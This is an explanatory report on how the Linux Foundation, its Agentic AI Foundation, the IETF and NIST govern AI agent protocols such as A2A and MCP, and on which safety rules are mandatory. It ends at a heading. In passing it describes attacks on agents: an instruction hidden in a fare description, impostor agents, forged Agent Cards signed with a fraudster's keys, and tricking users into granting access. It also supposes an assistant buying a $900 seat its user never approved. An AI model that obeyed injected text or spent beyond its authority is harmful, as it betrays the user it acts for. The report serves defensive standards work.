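# Standards Bodies and AI Agent Protocols, 2025–2026: Which Safety Requirements Are Mandatory

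## What agent protocols do and how a standard makes a rule mandatory

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation, its principal. When two agents serve different principals, or when an agent needs a tool run by someone else, both sides must agree beforehand which messages they will exchange and how each will treat them. A protocol specification is a document that sets out these rules. In 2025 and 2026, three bodies worked on such rules for AI agents: the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects; the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Working out which safety rules their documents make compulsory takes some care, because standards have their own conventions of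 wording.

### A rebooked flight

An airline cancels a traveller's connecting flight. She tells the assistant on her phone, an AI agent, to get her home by Friday night for at most $200 extra. The assistant has to deal with the airline's own rebooking agent, which acts for the airline. The airline would rather put her on a half-empty late flight or sell her an upgrade than give her a good seat for free.

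Several things can go wrong here, some without any malice. The agent that answers may be an impostor set up to collect card numbers. The assistant may have far more authority than the task requires, enough to cancel her return flight or spend her air miles. It may buy a $900 business-class seat she never approved, because the airline's agent described it as the last one on the plane. She may decide to arrange the trip by phone instead and find no way to withdraw the assistant's access. If she disputes the charge a month later, there may be no record of who agreed to what.

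*Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post presented as its author's personal opinion, describes a similar errand, in which a chatbot books a restaurant table in Shenzhen through another company's agent. It leaves open much the same questions: how agents find one another, how the second agent gets the diner's credentials, how to limit what it learns about her, and who confirms a payment. The post also raises the opposing concern of prompt fatigue, in which people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve.

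The assistant might use two protocols for the rebooking errand. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects one agent to another. Google began it and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. *AIエージェント・プロトコルとは*, IBM's Japanese-language introduction to agent protocols by Caballar and Stryker, describes a client agent that looks for a suitable remote agent, authenticates and hands over a task. The assistant could use A2A to find the airline's agent and ask for a new seat.

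The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Search Engine Journal's *MCP, A2A, NLWeb, And AGENTS.md* attributes its appeal to one shared interface, which replaces the custom connection otherwise needed for each pairing of AI model and tool. The assistant could use MCP to read the traveller's calendar and see whether a Friday morning flight would suit her.

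### Passwords, tokens and borrowed authority

*Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) defines authentication as verifying an identity claimed by a person, a computer system or a running program. Authorization is deciding what the requester may do. An airline may be sure that a request comes from a traveller's assistant and still have to decide whether the assistant may change her seat. Delegation is passing on authority, either from the traveller to her assistant or from the assistant to another agent that finds her a hotel.

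The crudest way to delegate would be to give the assistant her airline password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The assistant would have to store the password, typically in readable form. It would have full access to her account, with no time limit. She could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which would revoke access for all of them. A break-in at any one application would expose the password and everything it protected.

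OAuth 2.0, the IETF framework that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope of access and a particular lifetime. Hardt's own illustration is a printing service that needs somebody's photos, but the steps carry over to the flight:

1. The assistant (in OAuth's terms the client) sends the traveller to the airline's authorization server.
2. She logs in there and approves the request, so the assistant never sees her password.
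3. The server sends her back to the assistant with a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token.
4. The assistant presents the token to the airline's booking system, which checks it and serves the request.
5. When the token expires, the assistant may be able to get another with a refresh token, for the same scope or a narrower one.

This deals well with the excess of authority, up to a point. The authorization server defines the scopes, so the airline decides how narrowly the traveller can limit her permission. If it offers a single scope called "manage bookings", she cannot grant permission only to change Friday's flight. A valid token shows that she gave the assistant access to her bookings, but it doesn't prove that she agreed to a $900 fare. Hardt also defines only four roles (the owner of the account, the client, the authorization server and the server that holds the data),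 with no separate role for a hotel-finding agent that acts on the assistant's instructions.

Six kinds of safety requirement bear on the traveller's errand:

- Authentication: the assistant can check that the airline's agent belongs to the airline, and the airline can check whose assistant is calling.
- Authorization and delegation: the assistant gets authority for this errand only, and cannot pass on more than it has.
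- User approval: the traveller says yes before money moves.
- Revocation: she can withdraw the authority, and the airline's systems then stop honouring it.
- Audit: somebody keeps a record of who asked, who agreed and what followed.
- Agent behaviour: the agent keeps within limits on what it does with the messages it receives. The assistant should not, for instance, obey an instruction that somebody has hidden in a fare description.

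### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications mark the strength of a rule with a small set of capitalised words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119, defines these words for the IETF, which publishes its finished documents as RFCs. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but whoever ignores it has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks something optional, which one vendor may include and another omit.

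These words form a five-step scale together with a fourth wording, for a conditional MUST, and a fifth, for a matter declared out of scope. Here is one invented rule at each strength.

| Step | The rule as a specification might word it | What the traveller can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | An agent MUST obtain its user's approval before it completes a purchase. | Every assistant that conforms to the specification asks her. |
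| Conditional | An agent that uses the payments extension MUST obtain its user's approval before it completes a purchase. | Her assistant asks if it uses that extension. Otherwise the rule does not touch it. |
| Recommended | An agent SHOULD obtain its user's approval before it completes a purchase. | A developer with a good reason can leave the question out and still conform. |
| Optional | An agent MAY obtain its user's approval before it completes a purchase. | Nothing, unless she knows what her own assistant does. |
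| Out of scope | How an agent obtains its user's approval is beyond the scope of this specification. | Nothing from this document, though another may fill the gap. |

Hardt's text contains all five. An authorization server MUST require encryption for requests to the address that issues tokens. It MUST support the HTTP Basic login method for clients that hold a password, a conditional rule because some clients hold none. The address to which the user's browser returns SHOULD require encryption. Refresh tokens are optional. The server MUST verify the identity of the account's owner, but the method is outside the specification's scope.

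Conditional rules are the easiest to misread. A document can contain many MUSTs and still guarantee the user very little if most of them apply only to an optional feature.

Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174), settled that the key words carry their special meaning only in capitals, so a lower-case "must" is ordinary English. Leiba adds that a sentence can bind implementers without using any of these words. A plain statement such as "the server rejects expired tokens" may therefore be a requirement, and a count of the MUSTs in a specification is at best a rough guide to how many requirements it contains. Bradner notes that the force of the words also depends on the standing of the document, so a MUST in a draft that one person posted last week binds nobody.

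Even a real MUST may require less than it seems to. Schiller distinguishes "MUST implement" from "MUST use". Under a MUST-implement rule, developers have to build the security feature in, but whoever runs the software may switch it off. The airline's software, for example, would have to contain the code to prove its identity, but the airline could disable that code without breaking the rule. Schiller thinks this reasonable, because some operators work inside networks where the feature slows the software and adds little. For a traveller on the open internet, it makes a large difference which of the two a standard requires.

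Bradner also tells authors to use MUST sparingly, only where programs need it to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. Two agents can complete a sale without asking the traveller anything, so a mandatory approval rule would have to be justified by preventing harm. Bradner's one example of harm is a program that resends data too often. Billing a person for a seat she didn't want is quite different, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

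### Three kinds of body and their documents

An open-source foundation hosts projects under an organization that no single company owns. A project's specification usually sits in a public repository beside the code. Anyone can propose a change to either, and the project's maintainers accept or reject it. A rule becomes mandatory when they accept a sentence in the specification that says so. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation announced a foundation of this kind for agent projects, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF).

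Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, a working document that has no standing as a standard. Most drafts that advance do so in a working group, whose charter lists what it will produce. The IETF's steering group must approve the result before it is published as an RFC. Not every RFC sets a standard, and some only provide information. Leiba's clarification about capitals began as one person's draft and became an RFC with the status of "best current practice".

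The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus" instead of voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair of a working group asks for objections and judges whether the group has considered and answered each one. Sometimes the chair asks people to hum for or against a question to gauge opinion, but Resnick says the hum should start a discussion, not end it. A hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if the five have raised a technical point that nobody has answered. If someone objects that a draft gives the traveller no way to revoke her assistant's authority, the group owes that person a reasoned reply. The objector can't block the draft just by refusing to give way, but can appeal against the chair's finding. The IETF also values "running code", meaning working software, over designs on paper.

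A government institute such as NIST consults industry and researchers, publishes drafts for comment and issues guidance that private companies are free to ignore. NIST cannot make this guidance mandatory itself, but a law, a regulator or a large customer's contract can later require companies to follow it.

None of these bodies can by itself compel anyone to adopt what it publishes. A company that dislikes a safety rule can choose one of many rival protocols or write its own. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counts MCP, A2A, a discovery protocol that appeared this summer with authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, and three separate protocols that share the initials ACP. David Mooter, a Forrester analyst whom Branscombe interviewed, calls this proliferation a "land grab". The IETF blog post still argues for a standards body, on the grounds that work shaped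 by many vendors is usually adopted more widely than work by one.

### Whether safety belongs in the protocol at all

There are defensible reasons to leave safety rules out of a protocol. Engineers build networks in layers, with each specification covering one function. On this view, a message protocol should carry the assistant's request and leave the traveller's spending limits to OAuth or to the assistant's own design. Caballar and Stryker make a similar distinction, writing that agent protocols standardise communication but do not manage how agents coordinate or carry out their work. The protections needed also depend on the use. In Schiller's example of a building's heating controls, it matters a great deal who sends the commands but hardly at all whether an outsider can read them.

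The need for wide adoption can also keep a standard's requirements few or optional. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025), a position paper, argues for minimal standards as the way to make agent systems open, secure and widely used. It proposes four building blocks (messaging between agents, interoperable interactions, state management and discovery), none of which is named as a security mechanism. In Hardt's document, encryption for the browser's return trip stayed at SHOULD because, in 2012, a MUST would have been "a significant hurdle for many client developers". The same passage warns that going without encryption can have a severe impact on security.

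The main counterargument is that nobody can rely on a safeguard that the other party is free to omit. Manral (2007) applies this to IPsec, a family of protocols that protect internet traffic. The specification has to make certain algorithms mandatory so that all implementations have at least one in common. The same problem arises if an agent protocol makes proof of identity optional. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, software that includes an option must be ready to work with software that lacks it. If the assistant meets an airline agent that offers no proof and refuses to deal with it, the traveller may be stranded even though the airline is honest and only skipped the option. If the assistant goes ahead, an impostor can succeed by claiming to be another airline that skipped it, so the safeguard gives very little protection.

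Optional parts can also hinder the adoption they are meant to encourage. Hardt concedes that OAuth 2.0, with its many optional components, is on its own "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations", and he leaves later documents to specify the details.

Schiller reports that, in the IETF's experience, protocols meant only for protected networks ended up on the open internet, and by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to fix their security. That experience is why the IETF requires its standard protocols to use strong security, a policy that goes back to a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts. "Too late" may be too strong, since Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues deprecated some of OAuth's less secure modes in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. But that was in January 2025, more than twelve years after Hardt's document came out.

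The layering argument seems strongest where a person can protect herself by choosing her own software. The traveller can choose an assistant that asks before it spends, even if the protocol doesn't require it. The argument is much weaker for safeguards that depend on the other side, and most of her worries are of this kind: whether the airline's agent is genuine, whether the airline's systems honour a withdrawal of authority, and whether the airline keeps a record. The airline, in turn, cannot see whether the assistant ever asked her. If the protocol stated only that the assistant MUST ask, the airline would have just the developer's assurance that it did. To give the airline firmer evidence, the protocol would also have to require the assistant to send proof of her consent.

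## Who decides at the Linux Foundation: the Agent2Agent project and the Agentic AI Foundation

Eight people, each employed by a different technology company, can write such a rule into the A2A specification. They sit on a committee within the A2A project, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Since August 2026 the project has also belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a smaller foundation within the Linux Foundation with its own board, committees and membership dues. Many of the same companies are represented in both the project and the AAIF, so the two are easy to confuse, but paying AAIF dues does not give a company a vote on the text of A2A.

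### From Google's launch to the AAIF

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Linux Foundation (2025) said more than 100 companies already supported the protocol and promised to keep it vendor-neutral. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow supplied approving quotes for the foundation's announcement.

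Cisco contributed its own project, AGNTCY, to the Linux Foundation as well. AGNTCY is a collection of open-source components for agents, including a directory, an identity system and a messaging layer. Cisco began to build A2A support into these components, so the two projects complement each other more than they compete. IBM, by contrast, merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents the merger as a sign that the field was moving toward one shared standard.

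The Linux Foundation formed the AAIF on 9 December 2025. Its founding release, from the Linux Foundation (2025), named three projects:

- MCP, from Anthropic.
- goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.
- AGENTS.md, a format from OpenAI for the instructions that a software project's developers leave for coding agents.

Anthropic described the new body as "a directed fund under the Linux Foundation", in an announcement excerpted on the Agentic AI Foundation's *News* page.

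A2A was not among the three. For the next eight months, until August 2026, the Linux Foundation hosted both protocols, but only MCP belonged to the AAIF. When A2A was a year old, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) called MCP "another Linux Foundation project" and did not mention the AAIF.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) announced on 17 August 2026 that the Agent2Agent (A2A) project was joining it. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) described this the same day as a transfer from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to its foundation for agents. Ten days later, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed that the AAIF had accepted the project at its "Growth" stage. By late October, the AAIF's *Projects* page listed ten projects, which did not include AGNTCY.

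### How widely companies use the protocols

All the adoption figures below come from the two foundations themselves.

The Linux Foundation counted more than 50 organisations supporting A2A at its launch in April 2025 and more than 150 a year later. The AAIF's figure in August 2026 was still "over 150". Neither foundation defines support, and a company can publicly back a protocol without using it. The April 2026 release also reports more than 22,000 GitHub stars (developers' bookmarks of a project) and software kits in five programming languages, up from one. The AAIF's founding release of December 2025 claims more than 10,000 published MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data through the protocol, and says that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md.

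Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS have built A2A into their cloud platforms. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside phone apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can send messages or start calls through them. The Agentic AI Foundation says this happens with "dual authorization" but doesn't explain the phrase. If the description is right, the wording of A2A already affects ordinary phone users.

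The AAIF has also grown quickly. Its founding release listed 49 members, another 97 had joined by February 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported a total of 305 on 22 October. Axios put the launch membership at "fewer than 40", but the release's count of 49 is consistent with the 146 members the foundation reported in February.

### Who can change the A2A specification

A technical steering committee is responsible for all technical oversight of A2A. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, assigns the committee's eight seats by company: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints one employee and can remove or replace them. A representative who voted against their employer's interests could presumably lose the seat. The announcements of A2A's move to the AAIF mention no change to this committee.

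Suppose a developer who works for a passengers' association wants A2A to state that an agent MUST obtain its user's approval before it completes a purchase. The proposal would go roughly like this:

1. The developer raises it on GitHub, where the project wants people to discuss significant changes, with notice and time for comment. Anyone who accepts the charter's terms may contribute.
2. The committee looks for consensus.
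3. If it finds none, the members vote, with one vote each. At a meeting, at least half of them must be present, and a majority of those present decides. In an electronic vote, the proposal needs a majority of all the members.
4. If the proposal passes, a maintainer edits the text. Maintainers are contributors whom the committee has voted to trust with that power, and the committee can vote to remove them.

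With eight members, a proposal needs five votes to pass electronically, but only three at a meeting that four members attend. Three companies could therefore decide the matter for everyone who uses A2A. The charter makes exceptions to these voting rules for some decisions.

Under the IETF's rough consensus, a working group would have to give the passengers' association a reasoned reply. A2A's committee also aims for consensus, but a majority can reject the proposal without giving reasons.

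Optional add-ons to the protocol, called extensions, follow a second route. Under A2A Protocol's *extension and binding governance*, an experimental extension needs a production-quality implementation, adequate documentation, some evidence of adoption or interest, and people who will maintain it to become official. The committee must also vote to approve it, again with at least half the members present. A MUST inside an extension is only a conditional requirement. A developer who can't persuade the committee to put an approval rule in the main specification might get it into an extension more easily, but it would protect fewer people there.

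MCP, goose and AGENTS.md each have their own maintainers. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the AAIF's governing board and works for AWS, wrote that formal governance models would set out how each project makes changes. He also described a security problem that maintainers were working on. MCP connects programs that have no earlier relationship with each other, so an attacker can trick a user into granting access. Their work included a numbered proposal about how a program identifies itself to an OAuth server. In Nalley's account, the board has no part in drafting the fix.

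### What AAIF membership buys

The board and committees of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decide which projects the foundation takes in and how it spends its money. A company's say in those decisions depends on its membership tier. The dues given here are the ones the AAIF listed in October 2026 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

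| Tier | Dues | Say in the foundation's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board, and one representative on the technical committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared Gold seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | None | No vote and no seat on the board |

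The eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tier is limited to eight members, so it is full. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page of April 2026 describes the tier's benefit as "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Gold members had one representative on the board in early 2026, Zhong Wu of the e-commerce company Shopify.

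The technical committee consists entirely of Platinum representatives. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed an Anthropic employee as its chair and a Microsoft employee as co-chair. According to Nalley, the committee records its biweekly meetings and lets anyone watch. The foundation's guide for applicants says that a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members (five of the eight) to join, and then final approval from the governing board. The guide also says that a project's owner need not be a member of the foundation, and that a rejected project may reapply after as little as three months. Getting a project accepted doesn't give its contributor a seat on the board.

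All eight companies with seats on A2A's committee are also members of the AAIF. Google, Microsoft and AWS are Platinum members, and the other five are Gold members. These companies can raise their views in both bodies, but the bodies' formal powers are separate. Under the published rules, Anthropic can vote on whether the AAIF should host a project like A2A, but not on what A2A requires. SAP has a vote on A2A's requirements but no seat of its own on the AAIF's technical committee.

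### No reserved seat for safety or for users

Neither A2A's governance document nor the AAIF's membership terms reserve a seat for a safety or security specialist. In March 2026, none of the eight job titles on A2A's committee mentioned security, though titles are weak evidence of expertise. The governance document mentions security only once, where it makes the committee responsible for policies on reporting security issues. It does not require new versions of the specification to pass a security review before release.

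The AAIF's entry criteria follow the same pattern. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) explains how the foundation revised them. Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, came from Block. Projects now move through three stages, Sandbox, Growth and Impact, and the foundation judges them at each stage on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. To move from Sandbox to Growth, a project needs two unaffiliated organisations using it in production, six months of code contributions from at least two organisations, and a written growth plan sponsored by a member of the technical committee. None of these criteria covers safety or security. Surtani also lists "scanning" among the services that Sandbox projects do not receive, but does not say what the foundation scans for.

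Surtani lets projects in early because governance is easy to set up at the beginning and harder to add later. Schiller's account of security at the IETF supports the same view. If so, the Sandbox stage would be a good time to require at least a written account of how a project could harm its users. This requirement would shut out some of the small, promising projects that Surtani wants to attract, but it need not be demanding.

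Being a user does not give anyone a vote at the Agentic AI Foundation. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, joined as an Associate in May 2026, in a group of twelve that included the US Army and several universities (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). NIST and the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, joined on the same terms in October. Associates can take part in the foundation's work and propose new working groups, but they cannot vote.

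Paying for membership can partly change this. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member in October 2026, so a philanthropy may now put forward a candidate for the seat that Gold members share. A consumer group with fewer than 100 staff could pay $5,000 for Silver membership if it already belonged to the Linux Foundation, and $10,000 otherwise. It could then nominate people for committees, but it would have no guaranteed seat on any body that votes on projects. Membership also would not help it gain one of the eight seats on A2A's committee.

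### The AAIF's working groups

Work on safety inside the AAIF happens mostly in working groups, which the governing board set up by February 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page lists seven, and five of them bear on the safety requirements that matter to the traveller with the cancelled flight:

- Identity & Trust deals with how agents prove who they are and how permissions pass from one agent to another.
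- Security & Privacy is to set a benchmark for secure operation and develop ways to test agents against attack.
- Observability & Traceability covers audit and forensics.
- Agentic Commerce covers negotiation and the authorization of payments.
- Governance, Risk & Regulatory Alignment maps the work onto laws such as the EU AI Act.

The other two groups deal with reliability and multi-step business processes. Nalley brings up user approval in describing the identity group, which is to let agents act autonomously while "maintaining a human in the loop". None of the seven remits mentions revocation. The identity group could take it up under permissions, but nobody has assigned it to work out how the traveller withdraws her assistant's authority.

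Members of every tier may join a group. In May 2026 all seven chairs worked for Gold members: two each for Cisco and IBM, and one each for Shopify, Diagrid and Runlayer. OpenAI and Google supplied two of the co-chairs. So Platinum companies do not run the groups, which gives some other firms a real part in shaping the work. But the groups only make proposals, which go to the governing board and the technical committee, and a project's maintainers would still have to accept any change to a specification.

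By August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had added a shared workstream that maintains a glossary of agent terms and a map of existing projects, so that all the groups can use the same definitions. A rule about "delegation" is of little use if two groups mean different things by the word. The foundation's description of the groups that month set out their tasks but named no finished document on identity or security. The groups had been meeting for about six months, a short time for standards work.

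### Whether neutral governance protects users

The AAIF argues that A2A's governance is neutral because its partners include direct competitors, and such a coalition "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". If Google still owned A2A, it could change the protocol to suit its own products, and every company that had built on A2A would have to follow. Shared control makes that harder. The traveller also benefits, because her assistant and the airline's agent can work together even if they come from different suppliers, and she remains free to switch assistants.

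The day after the AAIF's launch, Melvin Carvalho quoted its Platinum dues on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, and wrote that the foundation "looks like a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source body, and said that such fees mostly pay for administrative staff.

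Cornejo is right that bodies of this kind normally charge companies. Criticizing the fees also doesn't address worries about the text of a specification, since no fee buys a seat on A2A's committee. The stronger complaint is that the charter gives those seats to eight named companies, several of which sell agents or the platforms on which customers build them, while airlines and their passengers have no vote.

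The foundation responds to worries about control by saying that its work is open. Nalley says the leaders' job is to make sure the projects evolve "transparently and collaboratively rather than under the proprietary control of a few companies". Outsiders can indeed propose changes to A2A and watch the technical committee's meetings, and a persistent contributor can become a maintainer. But this openness favours people whose employers pay them to take part. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the AAIF's blog, Pineda (2026) admits that even for members the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy", and it was probably no clearer to a volunteer from, for example, a passengers' association.

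The eight companies are rivals, so none would let another rewrite A2A so that only its own agents worked well. Rivalry restrains them much less where they share an interest that conflicts with the user's. For example, a mandatory approval step mainly benefits users, such as the person who would otherwise have paid $900 for a seat she didn't want. But it interrupts a sale, and every company that earns money from agents' purchases bears some of that cost.

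Some of the AAIF's members, however, are customers for agents and have good reasons to want protection. Bloomberg sits on the technical committee, and JPMorgan Chase and American Express are Gold members. A bank that lets agents handle money needs to know which agent made a request and to have a record of it. Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, said in October that new members were asking how agents authenticate and who is accountable when one acts for them. There is also some evidence that a committee of vendors will add security features. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, introduced cryptographic signatures that an agent can use to support its claimed identity.

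Vendor control therefore probably slows some safeguards more than others. Powerful customers support authentication and audit, but fewer of them support an easy way for a person to cancel their assistant's authority. Consumer Reports, the member most likely to ask for such a feature, cannot vote.

A2A's charter treats the eight company seats on its committee as a "startup phase" and calls for a permanent arrangement 18 months after the project began, which would be December 2026, unless the committee picks another date. The eight companies' representatives will decide on that arrangement. They may choose elections, seats for the leaders of subprojects or some other method, and they could reserve a seat for a security specialist or a consumer organisation.

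## What the Agent2Agent specification requires

Vendors still build to version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026. MuleSoft (2026), which makes software for connecting business systems, listed it as the protocol version for a connector released on 2 November. Under 1.0, an airline's agent must encrypt its traffic, authenticate the requests it receives and check what each caller may do. The specification requires much less on matters that could cost the traveller money, such as whether anyone asks her before the assistant accepts a $900 fare.

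### From Agent Card to finished task

In A2A's terms, the assistant is the client and the airline's agent is the server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in its text of April 2026, lets the two work together without showing each other their memory, tools or reasoning. A rebooking would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant fetches the airline agent's Agent Card, a short file that describes the agent. The usual place for it is a fixed path on the airline's own domain. The assistant can also find the card in a catalogue, or its developer can enter the address beforehand.
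2. The assistant reads which security schemes the airline's agent accepts. The specification provides for API keys, HTTP login methods, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a way of logging in that builds on OAuth) and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.
3. The assistant obtains credentials outside the protocol. With OAuth, this is the point at which the traveller logs in at the airline and approves the assistant's access. A2A has no messages for this step.
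4. The assistant sends a message, perhaps "Get this passenger home by Friday night for at most $200 extra". The credentials travel in the headers of this request and of every later one.
5. The airline's agent can reply directly, which would suit a question about baggage. For a rebooking it would more likely open a task and return the task's ID.
6. The assistant follows the task. It can ask for the status at intervals or keep a connection open for live updates. If the airline's agent supports push notifications, the assistant can instead supply an address for it to call.
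7. The result, such as a new ticket, comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output.

A task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause in the input-required state, when the agent needs more information. In the specification's example, the client sends "Book me a flight" and the agent pauses to ask for the departure and destination cities. The client answers with the same task ID, and the task continues.

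In the auth-required state, the agent needs a credential or someone's approval. For instance, the airline's agent might need permission to book a seat through a partner airline. The assistant can also ask to cancel a task, but this may fail, for example because the airline has already issued the ticket.

### What an Agent Card contains

Here is an invented card for the airline's agent, much shorter than a real one. The last column shows whether each field is required or optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

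| Field | In the airline's card | What the field does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| name, description | "Rebooking Agent", "Finds new seats after a cancellation" | Introduces the agent to people and to other agents | Required |
| version | 1.2.0 | Identifies this release of the agent | Required |
| supportedInterfaces | The agent's address, JSON-RPC, protocol version 1.0 | Gives the place and format for requests, in order of preference | Required |
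| capabilities | Live updates: yes. Push notifications: no | Lists the optional features that the agent supports | Required |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Plain text, JSON | Gives the data formats that the agent accepts and returns | Required |
| skills | "rebook-flight", with a description and tags | Describes the jobs that the agent can do | Required |
| provider | Example Airlines | Names the organisation that runs the agent | Optional |
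| securitySchemes | OpenID Connect, at the airline's login server | Tells the client which credentials to obtain | Optional |
| signatures | One signature, made with "key-1" | Lets the client check whether anybody has altered the card | Optional |

A conforming agent card can leave out the name of the company behind the agent, have no signature and require no credentials. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version with five fields (name, description, interfaces, version and skills).

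An agent may also keep a second, more detailed card for authenticated clients. The airline could use one to show extra services to its frequent flyers.

### How strong each rule is

Most of A2A's safety rules are in two parts of the specification, one on authentication and authorization and one on security considerations. Based on their operative words, the rules fall on the five-step scale as follows.

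| Rule | Operative words | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt traffic | "Production deployments MUST use encrypted communication" | Mandatory |
| Check the server's certificate | "SHOULD verify the A2A Server's identity" | Recommended |
| Authenticate requests | "MUST authenticate every incoming request" | Mandatory, though the card determines what there is to check |
| Sign the Agent Card | "MAY be digitally signed" | Optional |
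| Verify a card's signature | "SHOULD verify at least one signature" | Recommended |
| Check the caller's authorization | "MUST implement authorization checks" | Mandatory |
| Decide how much a caller may do | "not prescribed by the protocol" | Out of scope |
| Pause a task to obtain approval | "MUST transition the TaskState to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED" | Conditional |
| Allow revocation of credentials | "SHOULD implement credential revocation mechanisms" | Recommended |
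| Log security events | "SHOULD log security-relevant events" | Recommended |
| Keep an audit trail | "SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations" | Recommended |
| Guard against injected content | "MUST sanitize user-provided content" | Conditional |
| Name the principal | "not within A2A semantics" | Out of scope |

Push notifications add several MUSTs, all conditional. An agent that sends a notification must include credentials, and the client that receives it must check them. Without this check, anybody who learned the assistant's address could send it a false seat confirmation. The agent SHOULD refuse to send notifications to private network addresses, because an attacker could otherwise use the agent to reach machines behind the airline's firewall.

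### Whether the airline's agent is genuine

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traveller's messages, but a fraudster can run an encrypted server too. The assistant has to check the server's certificate to find out whose server it has reached, and A2A only recommends this check. Ordinary web software checks certificates unless a developer turns the check off, so the gap is smaller in practice.

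The airline's agent, in turn, must check incoming requests against "its declared authentication requirements". The card fields for declaring them are optional, so an agent that declares none arguably has nothing to check requests against. The specification doesn't distinguish between an agent that only gives out flight times, for which this may be harmless, and one that sells tickets, for which it would be reckless.

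The rule also sets no minimum quality for credentials. An API key would satisfy it, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lets a card specify that the key be sent in a header, a cookie or the query part of a web address. A key in a web address can easily end up in a log. An API key also tends to identify a program, not a person, so the airline might know which company's assistant was calling but not whom it was calling for.

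Card signatures address a different danger, tampering. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, explains that anyone who can alter or replace a card can send the client's requests to another host or remove a login requirement. To sign its card, the airline first puts it into a canonical form, with the properties in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that every program gets the same string from the same card. It signs this string with its private key and attaches the signature, an identifier for the key and, optionally, the address of its public keys. The assistant rebuilds the string from the card it received and uses the public key to check the signature, which fails if even one character of the signed content has changed.

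A valid signature still doesn't prove that the airline made the card. A fraudster could copy the card, replace the agent's address with his own, sign the copy and supply the address of his own public keys. The signature would pass. An assistant can detect the forgery by keeping a list of keys it already trusts, but the specification makes that list optional ("MAY").

In *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the AAIF's site, Ghumare (2026) also distinguishes a card's integrity from its owner's identity. Ghumare still recommends client verification as the first security task, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you".

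The specification gives slightly different advice about verifying signatures in two places. In one passage, clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card, which implies that they shouldn't trust an unsigned one. In another, clients SHOULD verify signatures "when present", so a missing signature is not a reason to distrust a card. An assistant that followed the stricter passage would reject airlines whose agents fully conform to the specification but whose cards are unsigned.

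The rule that makes signing optional (MAY) matters more than the recommendation to verify (SHOULD), because an assistant can't verify a signature that the airline never made. The assistant's user is safest when the card comes straight from the airline's domain over a connection whose certificate the assistant has checked. A signature is most useful when the card comes from a catalogue. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard catalogue, so each developer has to find or build one.

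### What the assistant may do, and who approves it

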